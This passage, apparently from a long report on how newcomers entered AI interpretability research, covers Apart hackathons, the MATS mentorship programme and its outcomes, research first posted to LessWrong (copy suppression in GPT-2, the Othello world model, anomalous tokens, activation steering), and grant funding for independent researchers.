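| | November 2025 | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 45 | 55 | 50+ |
| Participants | 5,000+ | 6,000+ | 8,700+ |
| Reports or projects | 485 | not given | 1,700+ |
| Publications | 22 peer-reviewed | 22 peer-reviewed | 60+ |

The early 2026 figures come from Apart Research's page on the events site Meetup, and the latest from its *About* page. The publication count probably jumped from 22 to more than 60 because the newer figure is not limited to peer-reviewed work. Dividing 22 papers by 485 reports gives 4.5 per cent, but this is only a rough guide to an entry's chances of publication, because the papers came largely through the fellowship.

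Apart also counted 30 people who had found positions at more than 20 organisations, or about one for every 170 participants. It admitted that it had tracked little about people at local sites, so the true number could be higher, but some of the 30 would have found such work anyway. One former fellow, Luke Marks, estimated that the programme had saved one and a half to two years. This estimate does address the programme's effect, but Apart chose the example for a fundraising appeal.

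### Hackathons in 2026

The events have become much bigger. An Apart hackathon on manipulation by AI in January 2026 drew more than 500 participants and 70 projects (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey et al., 2026, *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*). Another had 17 sites across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and received 216 entries. A political scientist who had never attended a hackathon organised the Bogotá site, where 33 people took part and 25 of them submitted a report. Most had never done AI safety research. The site cost about $104 per person, excluding the organiser's unpaid time, which was the main obstacle to doing more.

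Judging has become harder as well. In September 2026, 971 people signed up for an event on responding to AI incidents, and Apart received 234 entries. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight of them. Apart suggested 20 to 30 minutes for each, including written feedback. At that rate, one person would need 78 to 117 hours to judge them all, so Apart has to divide them among many judges. Even a single judge may be inconsistent. Schipper wrote a script to check the scores and found that the standard had slipped by three quarters of a level between the first report and the last.

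Interpretability is no longer the hackathons' main subject, and Apart's own researchers now concentrate on harmful manipulation by AI. The November 2026 event, Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), was about groups of AI agents that negotiate and trade. The next, Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), runs from 11 to 13 December and is about distinguishing agents that act on their own from agents that a person is steering. Hoelscher-Obermaier, who entered the first hackathon with the Louvre experiment, is now one of Apart's advisers, and Shlegeris of Redwood sits on its board.

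## Mentorship programmes as a way into the field

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) gave newcomers an experienced supervisor for months, whereas hackathon teams usually heard from an expert only after submitting their work. The programme covers AI safety in general and first ran in the winter of 2021 to 2022. Some of the best-known newcomer projects in interpretability began there, including the docstring circuit and "Toy Models of Universality", the first study of networks that combine permutations.

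### From application to extension

Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe the fifth round, held in the winter of 2023 to 2024, in MATS's own retrospective. MATS chooses its mentors first, using criteria such as how much their research might reduce the risk of a catastrophe and what they would do without the programme. Money was short that winter, so MATS rationed places among the mentors, who then picked participants from their own applicants. Of the 429 applicants, 63 (15 per cent) got in. Individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent.

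Mentors set their own entrance tests. One asked for the applicant's favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines gradual change, sudden jumps and chance. Another asked what an applicant could learn about a model's training from its outputs alone.

| Phase | Dates | What scholars did |
|---|---|---|
| Training | November to December 2023 | Nanda's trainees took an online course that ended in a research sprint |
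| Research | January to March 2024 | Scholars worked under a mentor, mostly in Berkeley, wrote a research plan and gave a ten-minute talk |
| Extension | April to July 2024 | Some scholars continued in London, in Berkeley or remotely, with less supervision |

MATS mentors met their scholars at least weekly, and the median scholar reported two hours of communication with their mentor a week. MATS also employed research managers, who regularly asked scholars about their progress and obstacles and passed the answers on to mentors.

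Fifty scholars applied for the extension, and 36 were accepted based on their mentor's endorsement, their research plan and whether they had found outside funding. According to MATS, most of them felt that ten weeks was long enough to build momentum but far too short to produce publishable results.

### Why MATS cut back on interpretability

At the end of the research phase, 52 per cent of the scholars' talks were about interpretability, and 37 per cent were about mechanistic interpretability. Nanda's ten scholars made up 16 per cent of the cohort, so other mentors probably supervised more than half of the mechanistic work. Rocket and colleagues thought the subject was over-represented and planned to reduce its share in the next round in favour of evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that people cannot easily check) and control (limiting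 the harm an untrustworthy system could do).

MATS wanted to support a range of research in case some lines turned out to be useless, though it did not argue that interpretability had failed. It was also wary of its own influence. It estimated that about 500 people did technical AI safety research, so a cohort of 60 was equal to 12 per cent of the field, and its choice of mentors could tilt the field towards one subject. Applicants would not have corrected the imbalance on their own, because mechanistic interpretability was still popular with both scholars and prospective mentors.

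### How Nanda chose and supervised scholars

Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and no more than 16, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him how far they got. The task is closer to research than an interview is, and it gives people without credentials a chance to compete with doctoral students. It also favours people who can spare the time and already know the tools.

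Thirty people went on to the training phase. For three weeks they watched Nanda do research live, attended his lectures and read papers together, including Anthropic's framework for transformers and Redwood's indirect object study. They also debated whether the field was useful. Then they did a two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose ten of them, mainly on their sprint results, to continue their sprint projects in the research phase. Another 14 people followed the training without competing for a place.

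The training could also help people who did not reach the in-person phase. Jay Bailey, who built the shared spreadsheet of open problems, took the training in the winter of 2022 to 2023 but did not get an in-person place. Bailey later wrote that the training was a good way to find out whether to pursue interpretability in the long term. By 2025 Nanda had expanded the application task to about 12 hours and was taking around 32 people into training for about eight research places.

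Nanda then met for an hour and a half a week with each pair of scholars, who did the programming and made most daily decisions themselves. His main contribution was judgement about which problem to work on, when to give up on it, which experiment could distinguish between two explanations and when the evidence was strong enough. In his view, people acquire this judgement slowly, because research gives poor feedback, but can apply it quickly. One experienced person can therefore guide several pairs at once.

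In a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda described three ways of doing research: trying to confirm a guess, trying to break it, and exploring more or less at random when he was confused. Exploring had been the most productive for him, but he tried to break his own ideas because he worried about wishful thinking, a danger that one of his scholars' best-known projects ran into.

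### What attention head 10.7 does

In the summer 2023 round, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing worked out the main role of one attention head in GPT-2 Small. McDougall and Conmy already had experience in the field. McDougall had written most of ARENA's original course material, and Conmy had led the work on the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC. Nanda was their main supervisor, and Thomas McGrath also advised them.

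Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers in Redwood's indirect object circuit, where it seemed only to make the model's answers worse. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined what the head, which they write as L10H7, does on ordinary web text. They found that it mostly stops the model from repeating words it has just seen. For example, given the prompt "All's fair in love and", it makes the model less likely to predict "love" again.

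1. Earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text.
2. At "and", head 10.7 picks up this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which lets "war" come out on top.

Without head 10.7, the model predicts "love and love". In Redwood's sentences, the name mover heads predict "Mary", and head 10.7 suppresses that name as it would any other repeated word, though not enough to change the answer. The same mechanism seems to explain why some heads that Anthropic's researchers had observed lower the token that an induction head would predict. Across several families of models, heads that suppressed the name in sentences like Redwood's strongly tended to suppress induction predictions too, and vice versa. A researcher who had studied only one of these tasks could easily have concluded that the head specialised in that task.

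McDougall and colleagues first checked the head's behaviour on real text. They sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that the head improved most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. A case counted as copy suppression if a token from earlier in the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Eighty per cent of the sampled cases qualified.

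They then looked for the same mechanism in the weights. One set of weights determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were words such as "of" and "the", which are no more likely to appear again after appearing once. On real text, where the head moves messier information, the figure was 78.2 per cent.

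Another set of weights determines where the head attends. The researchers gave the head a query made only of one token's unembedding vector, which represents a prediction of that token, and compared it with every token the head might attend to. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the predicted token itself was the strongest match. The match was much weaker when the query came from a token's input representation instead. This suggests that the head was not simply matching similar vectors, which was a possibility because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them.

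These results cover nearly the whole vocabulary, so they are much better evidence than a handful of examples. Their weakness is that the residual stream at a real "and" contains much more than one predicted word.

### How much of the head this explains

To measure how much of the head's effect was copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does. At each position, they kept only what the head brought from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly expected to come next. From each of those, they kept only the part that lowered that token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages and measured the shift in the model's predictions by KL divergence:

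share explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression left) / (shift with the whole head removed)

For example, if removing the head changed the predictions by 0.100, and keeping only its copy suppression changed them by 0.023, copy suppression would account for 77 per cent of the head's effect. The actual result was 76.9 per cent, but other versions of the test gave very different numbers.

| Test | Share explained |
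|---|---|
| Restrict only what the head writes | 81.1% |
| Restrict only which tokens it takes information from | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Both, scored by the average change in loss | 82% |
| Both, scored by the size of each change in loss | 45% |
| Recompute attention from the predicted token alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments | 61% |

The last two rows test a stronger claim. In the 76.9 per cent test, the head still computes attention normally, using the full residual stream, and the researchers discard only part of its output. The stricter test computes attention to each earlier token using only the part of the query that points along that token's unembedding. If the head attended to "love" purely because the model was predicting "love", this should do little damage. But only 25 per cent of the effect survived, even though the head's output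 was unrestricted.

The worst failures often involved names and other capitalised words. The researchers therefore let the head respond to related forms of a word, such as "pier" and "Pier", and fitted two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This raised the score to 61 per cent on text they had not used for the fitting. But this version has about 100,000 fitted numbers, so it no longer tests the simple explanation. A figure of 30 to 40 per cent came up in Nanda's argument with Redwood that December. It lies between the two results but does not appear in the paper.

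There is good evidence that the head suppresses words the model is about to repeat, but the account of how it finds those words is incomplete. The score of 76.9 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50 per cent under the same kind of restriction. However, no other head scored higher, and the score rose to 88.1 per cent in the 1 per cent of cases where the head mattered most.

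The two loss-based scores differ because head 10.7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, which the average doesn't show. KL divergence has a different limitation, since changes to tokens that were already unlikely barely affect it.

*All's Fair in Love and Love* (2023), the team's blog post about the project, openly describes how they went wrong. For a long time they were convinced that the head searched for the predicted token's unembedding, because they had run only experiments that would support this idea. The stricter test showed otherwise, and they never identified what else the head was using. Their first piece of advice to later scholars was to try to disprove an idea as soon as possible.

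Rushing had come across copy suppression independently while studying why removing the name movers does so little damage to the indirect object circuit. Without them, the model predicts the name "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress and stop pushing it down. This accounted for 39 per cent of the recovery in later layers. The backup heads work differently, attending to the name more once the name movers stop copying it. Rushing also spent almost two weeks on complicated ablations to support another idea, although the results kept failing to confirm it. Rushing later suggested that comparing one's instincts with a mentor's would be a good way to learn when to stop. Having a mentor was evidently not enough to prevent either mistake, though the team caught both.

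McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) published the work at a conference workshop a year later, adding results for Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both models had heads that suppress copying, but these were weaker than in GPT-2 Small. On Redwood's task, the Llama heads did not split into a group that raised the right name's score and a group that lowered it, so larger models may solve the task differently.

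Another project by Nanda's scholars found in 2024 that chat models' refusals of harmful requests depend on a surprisingly simple internal signal.

### What scholars published

In its retrospective on the 2024 extension, MATS reported that about 75 per cent of the 36 scholars had published their research in some form, including forum posts and code. It also reported that 57 per cent had peer-reviewed papers, but described this in one place as a share of the scholars who had published and in another as a share of all scholars, so the true proportion of the cohort is either 43 or 57 per cent. Before the extension, mentors had judged that 43 of the 56 scholars they assessed, or 77 per cent, could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year if they wanted to. That looks optimistic, though some papers may have come out later.

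In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds. Of the 72 who replied, 68 per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. At the time of the survey, 78 per cent were working on alignment, either in a job or independently.

The 72 were only 46 per cent of the alumni, and people whose research had gone well may have been keener to answer. There must have been about 157 alumni in all, of whom 85 did not reply. If none of those 85 had published, the true rate would be

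49/157 = 31 per cent

and if all of them had, it would be

(49 + 85)/157 = 85 per cent

Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range much.

Nanda's scholars seem to have done especially well. By August 2025 he had mentored about 50 junior researchers over three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. He also counted 15 papers at leading conferences. Seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. The extension retrospective found no clear case of a scholar joining a frontier company within five months as planned, although most had hoped to join one. Nanda's figures cover a longer period, and he led a team at one such company, DeepMind, where Conmy, one of the seven, worked for him.

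### How much of this MATS caused

MATS tries to select people who are likely to succeed. Rocket and colleagues wrote that they would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Forty per cent of accepted scholars got full marks on a programming test, compared with 15 per cent of applicants. Twenty-eight per cent of the cohort had a doctorate or were working towards one. Nanda then filtered his trainees a second time by watching them do research. Many of these people would probably have published something without MATS.

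At the start of the winter round, MATS asked its scholars what they would most likely have been doing without the programme. More than a third said independent alignment research, 24 per cent without a mentor and 13 per cent with one. Another 21 per cent would have been at a technology company doing unrelated work, and 13 per cent would have been taking classes. MATS could make the largest difference for these last two groups, because it changed what they worked on. For those who would have done alignment research anyway, it mostly added supervision and peers.

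Alumni generally thought MATS had helped them. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, though "possibly" is a weak claim. Ten per cent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. Only 8 per cent said it had made the work much better. A few thought they had lost out by taking part. One thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in a machine learning job, and another came away feeling out of place in AI safety.

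Comparing scholars who narrowly got in with applicants who narrowly missed out would be a better test. Nanda's stream comes close to allowing this, since in 2023 he trained three times as many people as he kept. But those he turned down had already had a month of his teaching, so the comparison would show only what the research phase adds, not the effect of the whole programme. In one round in 2025, he also helped eight to ten people who had not reached the research phase write papers based on their sprints. That so many wrote papers anyway suggests that selection and the first month account for a good deal of the scholars' success.

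MATS also competed with other programmes for participants and mentors. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran its Astra Fellowship that winter and paid participants at the same rate. One MATS scholar would otherwise have joined Astra, and some mentors would have supervised people in another programme. If a person could have joined either of two programmes, their later work is not entirely an effect of the one they joined.

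Finally, publication counts don't account for the time mentors spend. Seventy-four per cent of the mentors who answered a survey said that mentoring took time from their existing research projects. The field gains only if the scholars' work, during the programme and afterwards, is worth more than the research their mentors gave up.

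## Findings first published as forum posts

MATS alumni who published research did so most often on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users write about reasoning and, increasingly, about AI. Its companion site, the Alignment Forum, carries posts by its members and suitable posts that moderators copy from LessWrong. The "an" neuron finding and the first analysis of grokking both appeared on these sites.

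A post goes online as soon as its author submits it. Moderators look over newcomers' first posts, but no referees review them. Readers vote on the post, with established users' votes counting for more, and comment publicly underneath. The author can reply there and correct the text. In five prominent cases, the first paper on the finding appeared 3 to 15 months after the post.

| Finding | Post | First paper |
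|---|---|---|
| How a network learns modular addition | August 2022 | January 2023 |
| Sparse autoencoders undo superposition | December 2022 | September 2023 |
| Tokens that GPT-3 cannot repeat | February 2023 | May 2024, by other researchers |
| An Othello network's linear map of the board | March 2023 | September 2023 |
| Steering a model by adding a vector | May 2023 | August 2023 |

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report in which sparse autoencoders recovered known features from mostly artificial data. Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and others applied the method to small Pythia language models in a follow-up paper.

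### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT-style network on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation could not explain this, because a network retrained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

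To find out whether the network represented the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. These probes predicted whether a given square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at best. The researchers then adjusted the activations step by step until the output of such a probe matched a different board. The network switched to moves that were legal on the new board, so it was using the board information in its activations.

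Nanda distrusted probes with a hidden layer because they can do some of the computing themselves, which makes it hard to tell what the network has worked out. The result also cast doubt on a common assumption in the field, that networks represent each feature as a direction in the residual stream. Researchers can split a direction into contributions from each head and layer, but they have no such method for an arbitrary non-linear code.

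Nanda spent a weekend looking inside the network and posted the results in March 2023. Some neurons seemed to respond on alternate moves. One in layer 5 responded on odd moves if D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves if the colours were reversed. For the player about to move, the two cases are equivalent. The network was recording whether each disc was "mine" or "yours", and the colours those words referred to swapped with every move.

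This explains why the linear probes failed. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is.

| About to move | Disc | t | m | t × m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The disc's colour is the product t × m, but a linear probe can only compute

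a × m + b × t + c

For the two black discs this gives a + b + c and −a − b + c, which average c. The values for the two white discs also average c, so no choice of a, b and c can put both black discs above a threshold and both white discs below it. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda suspected that the original probes had learned to do this.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, confirmed the result with more careful tests. They report the accuracy of each kind of probe at each layer, and the best figures are:

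| Probe | Classes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the likeliest state) | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The paper also strengthened what Nanda had called the weakest part of the post. Nanda had changed the network's moves by reversing a square's "mine or yours" direction, but only in a few examples, and had to adjust the strength by hand. Andrew Lee, who ran all the experiments for the paper, tested 1,000 positions. He compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on each altered board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves predicted and the legal moves missed. Without intervention, the network averaged 2.72 errors. Adding a single vector at each layer cut this to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from the original step-by-step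 method.

Martin Wattenberg had helped write the study that Nanda was correcting. Before the post appeared, he had argued that the network's representation was truly non-linear, while Chris Olah of Anthropic had predicted an underlying linear one. Both commented on Nanda's draft.

In a comment on the post, one reader worried that researchers would keep finding the circuits they could understand and miss the ones they could not. Nanda agreed that the Othello result was no real evidence against this. The paper later reported something similar. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. It may use a simpler shortcut when few squares are left, but Nanda and colleagues did not identify it.

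Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) presented the work at BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop, that December. Later papers support the main claim. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear representation of the board, generally clearer in later layers, and changed the network's moves by editing it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several language models with a different method and reached up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching their internal representations to squares. But Othello is an easy case. Nanda pointed out that a network that only predicts legal moves can use a quarter of its residual stream for the board, while a language model has many other uses for the space.

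### Tokens that GPT-3 could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) discovered a set of strange tokens by accident during two months at SERI MATS. They were writing a program that searched for the prompt most likely to make a model produce a chosen word. The search moves among the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, so they wanted to know how these vectors were arranged. They sorted the 50,257 tokens shared by GPT-2 and GPT-3 into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. Most clusters contained related words, but the same strange tokens kept appearing at the centres, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

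The strange tokens were those whose embedding vectors lay closest to the average of all the vectors. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed that they were those with the shortest vectors. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.06 from the average, compared with 1.00 for a typical token. GPT-2 Small showed the same pattern. Soon afterwards, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reported that the strange tokens in GPT-2 XL instead tended to be as far from the average as possible.

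When asked to repeat the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". An early instruction-following version of GPT-3 responded to similar tokens with evasions, insults and unrelated words. One reply was "You are a banana." The answers also changed from run to run at a setting that should have made them identical. *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a tweet from 2 February, invited people to try this themselves.

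To find more of these tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand. They then asked ChatGPT to repeat those in lists of 50, and it failed on 374. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused" (ChatGPT completed "ignty" as "sovereignty", for example) and the other 133 as "truly weird".

They also ran a controlled test on three models with public weights. Each prompt contained three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string for the model to copy.

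| Model | Strange tokens copied | Ordinary words copied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 |

All three models could copy random letters and digits nearly as well as words, or better, so unfamiliar spelling was not the problem.

The explanation came partly from the post and partly from a comment by Nanda.

1. Developers build the list of tokens by repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. A username that appears often enough in the sample becomes a single token.
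2. They then train the model on other text, which they have filtered more heavily. The username may hardly ever occur there.
3. Training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token occurs. The vector for the username stays close to its random starting value, so the model receives a meaningless input when somebody finally types the name.
4. Training adjusts the output side at every step, and the username is almost never the right answer. The model learns to give it a very low logit and so cannot say it.

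Rumbelow and Watkins had proposed the first two steps but admitted that they could not explain why the tokens gathered near the average. Nanda added the other two. He also noted that GPT-2 uses the same vector for a token's input and output, so patterns among its vectors might not carry over to GPT-3. To check this, he needed a public model with GPT-2's tokens but separate input and output vectors, and he did not know of one. Another reader pointed out that GPT-J fit that description.

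Other readers traced several of the names to a leaderboard for a Reddit community whose members count upwards, one number per comment. Someone who had written a bot for a Pokémon fan community joined the discussion to explain why its name was on the list.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) turned this into a method that works on almost any open model. In models with separate input and output vectors, they looked for unusually short input vectors, since vectors that training never adjusts tend to start short or shrink. In models like GPT-2, they looked for vectors that resembled those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1 per cent or more.

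OLMo's public training data made it possible to check the method. The scores closely followed how often each token had occurred in training. Prompting with nearly every token in the vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, of which the 2 per cent shortlist had already included 175 (92 per cent).

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J | 50,400 | 200 |
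| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 |

Comparing GPT-J with Pythia gives good evidence for the explanation. Both were trained on the Pile, but GPT-J uses GPT-2's token list, while Pythia's list was built from the Pile itself. GPT-J has 14 times as many bad tokens as Pythia. Land and Bartolo confirmed that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a bad token in GPT-J and in Microsoft's Phi-2, which also uses GPT-2's list, but did not confirm this in GPT-2.

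OpenAI had apparently fixed ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but developers have kept making the same mistake. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes a token, " Nameeee", that DeepSeek's models interpreted as an emoji or a mathematical expression. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* shows that a model trained to follow instructions makes the same odd errors on such tokens as its base model, so outsiders could use them to work out which of OpenAI's models were related.

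### Steering GPT-2 by adding a vector

In May 2023, Alex Turner and four colleagues posted a way to change what GPT-2 XL writes without retraining it. Their best-known example starts with the prompt "I hate you because".

1. They ran the model on the single word "Love" and saved the residual stream just before layer 6. They did the same for "Hate".
2. They subtracted the second from the first and multiplied the difference by 5.
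3. They ran the model on the prompt, added the result to the stream before layer 6 and let the remaining layers run normally.

In symbols:

new stream = stream for the prompt + 5 × (stream for "Love" − stream for "Hate")

If the stream had only two numbers, it might be (2, 1) for the prompt, (3, 0) for "Love" and (1, 0.5) for "Hate". Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" gives (2, −0.5). Multiplying that by five gives (10, −2.5), and adding the result to the prompt's stream gives (12, −1.5). GPT-2 encodes "Love" as one token and "Hate" as two, "H" and "ate", so the addition changes only the positions of "I" and "hate" in the prompt. Attention carries the effect to later positions.

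The unsteered model continued the prompt with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Other vectors made the model write angrily, bring up weddings or place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The team picked the best of about three attempts for the examples, so typical results were less striking.

Simple tests suggested that the vectors carried meaning. Adding a random vector as large as the unscaled "Anger" minus "Calm" difference did not noticeably change what the model wrote about. Adding only the input vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20, without the processing from earlier layers, also had little effect, so the method did more than insert an extra word into the prompt. A "wedding" vector made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings and no worse at predicting unrelated ones.

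Gavin Leech of the University of Bristol then helped turn the post into a paper, first titled *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). Leech's page for the paper, which still describes it as a preprint, records 190 hours of work by Leech alone, or nearly five full-time weeks. The later version, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, presents steering as an addition to prompting and retraining, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues think leave some of a model's abilities unused. The paper lists Turner and David Udell as independent researchers.

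The method's immediate successor made the vectors less dependent on one choice of words. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024), Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, collected many pairs of examples, one showing a behaviour such as making up facts and the other showing its opposite. They averaged the differences in activations within the pairs and added the result at every position after the user's prompt. Nanda's MATS scholars used a similar average in 2024 to isolate the signal behind chat models' refusals.

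Averaging did not make steering reliable. Daniel Tan and others tested averaged vectors on many behaviours in 2024 and found that the effect varied greatly from one prompt to the next. A vector could even push the model in the wrong direction, and for some behaviours it stopped working well when the researchers changed the instructions around the question. In a large comparison on Google's Gemma 2 models in early 2025, asking for the desired content in the prompt worked better than adding vectors. Steering is still a good way to test what a direction inside a model represents, but the evidence that it can control a model's behaviour is much weaker than the first examples suggested.

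### What posting gained and cost

Other researchers could use the Othello result about five months before the paper came out. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, which appeared a month after the paper, still cites the blog post for the linear code.

Posts can also include failed experiments. Turner's team described spending an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2 XL speak French, without success. They also failed to make the model follow a rule, such as adding a special phrase whenever it mentioned a goose. A reader then tried to get French by combining 56 additions built from sentences that switched from English to French partway through. This made the smallest GPT-2 produce text that looked like French but made no sense. Turner tried the same method on GPT-2 XL and suspected that such a large addition was overwriting the prompt. A conference paper would probably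 have left out the original failure, so readers would not have known to work on it.

The team was also puzzled that an "Anger" vector still worked at 2,000 times its normal size, while a "wedding" vector ruined the text at 100 times. They could explain why the Anger vector still worked. Each layer rescales the stream before processing it, so beyond a certain size, making the vector larger hardly changes the layer's input. They did not know why the wedding vector failed at a smaller multiple. It came from "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", and one reader guessed that much the same kind of person would say either.

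Whether anyone checks a particular claim in a forum post is largely a matter of luck. Turner's team had written that adding "Love" and subtracting "Hate" worked better than adding "Love" alone. One reader compared outputs from the two methods without knowing which was which, and judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the combination more loving 12 times, with no difference in coherence. When this reader asked for the evidence, Turner replied that the claim came from early tests with other words and that there was no experiment to cite. A referee might have asked the same question before publication, but the claim was already public, and only people who read far down the comments would learn of the doubt.

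Votes are a poor substitute for checking because readers also upvote posts that entertain them. One reader was baffled that *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* had become the tenth most upvoted post in the site's history, given that it described "some oddity of the tokenization process". Academic interest was more modest. MATS, which lists the post under Cooper and Watkins (Cooper is another of Rumbelow's surnames), counts 18 citations.

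Rumbelow and Watkins had also missed an earlier LessWrong post on GPT-2's token vectors that reported the crowded region near the average. The earlier post included a guess that the region was a wastebasket for tokens that were common in the text used to build the token list but rare in the training text. They learned of the post from a comment. Another reader told them that automated searches for prompts that force a chosen output dated back to at least 2019.

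The longest argument about prior work took place under the steering post. A commenter, Dan H, objected that Turner's team had put a closely related paper from December 2022 in a footnote. The method in that paper is to retrain a model on a task, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and then add the difference to the model's weights to strengthen the skill or subtract it to weaken the skill. Turner's team answered that their method changes activations, not weights, and needs no retraining. Another reader added that it therefore needed far less compute. Dan H accepted that it was more efficient but wanted a direct comparison of how well the two methods worked, for example at making a model less abusive. He also doubted that many of the site's readers knew the field well enough to judge what was new.

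One participant replied that posting on LessWrong was more like submitting a paper to a journal than publishing a finished one, and that such comments were the review. A journal, however, can delay publication until the researchers run the missing experiment. Dan H's comments led to a new paragraph on related work.

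## Grants for independent researchers and their later careers

Forum posts are unpaid, so people who wanted to do independent research full time needed savings, a stipend or a grant. Much of the grant money came from a few funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time.

### Who paid

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made many of the small grants to individuals. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on the 16 months from January 2022, lists 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000. Jay Bailey received $79,120 in June 2022 for work on AI safety and built the shared spreadsheet of open problems the following year. David Lindner and Jérémy Scheurer received a total of $4,300 to take part in Redwood's residency, and both mentored at MATS the following winter. MATS itself received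 $316,000 from the fund in June 2022.

Open Philanthropy mostly supported organisations, including Redwood and ARENA, but it also recommended $70,000 for Nanda's independent research. Manifund, a funding platform, instead used regranting, which gives people who know the field their own budgets and lets each of them make grants without a committee. According to Manifund (2025), the money can reach a recipient within a week of the decision, whereas the LTFF's median response time was 29 days. Lightspeed Grants also provided funding, and programmes such as MATS arranged stipends for their participants.

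### What a month of research cost

The funders' records make it possible to divide each award by its length.

| Researcher | Date | Purpose | Award | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | October 2022 | Prevent hidden messages in readable representations | $20,000 | 6 | $3,333 |
| Joshua Reiners | April 2023 | Find interpretable directions in GPT-2 Small's early residual stream | $16,300 | 4 | $4,075 |
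| Logan Smith | 2023 | Sparse autoencoders | $40,000 | 6 | $6,667 |
| Joseph Bloom | February 2023 | Circuits in transformers that choose actions | $50,000 | 6 | $8,333 |
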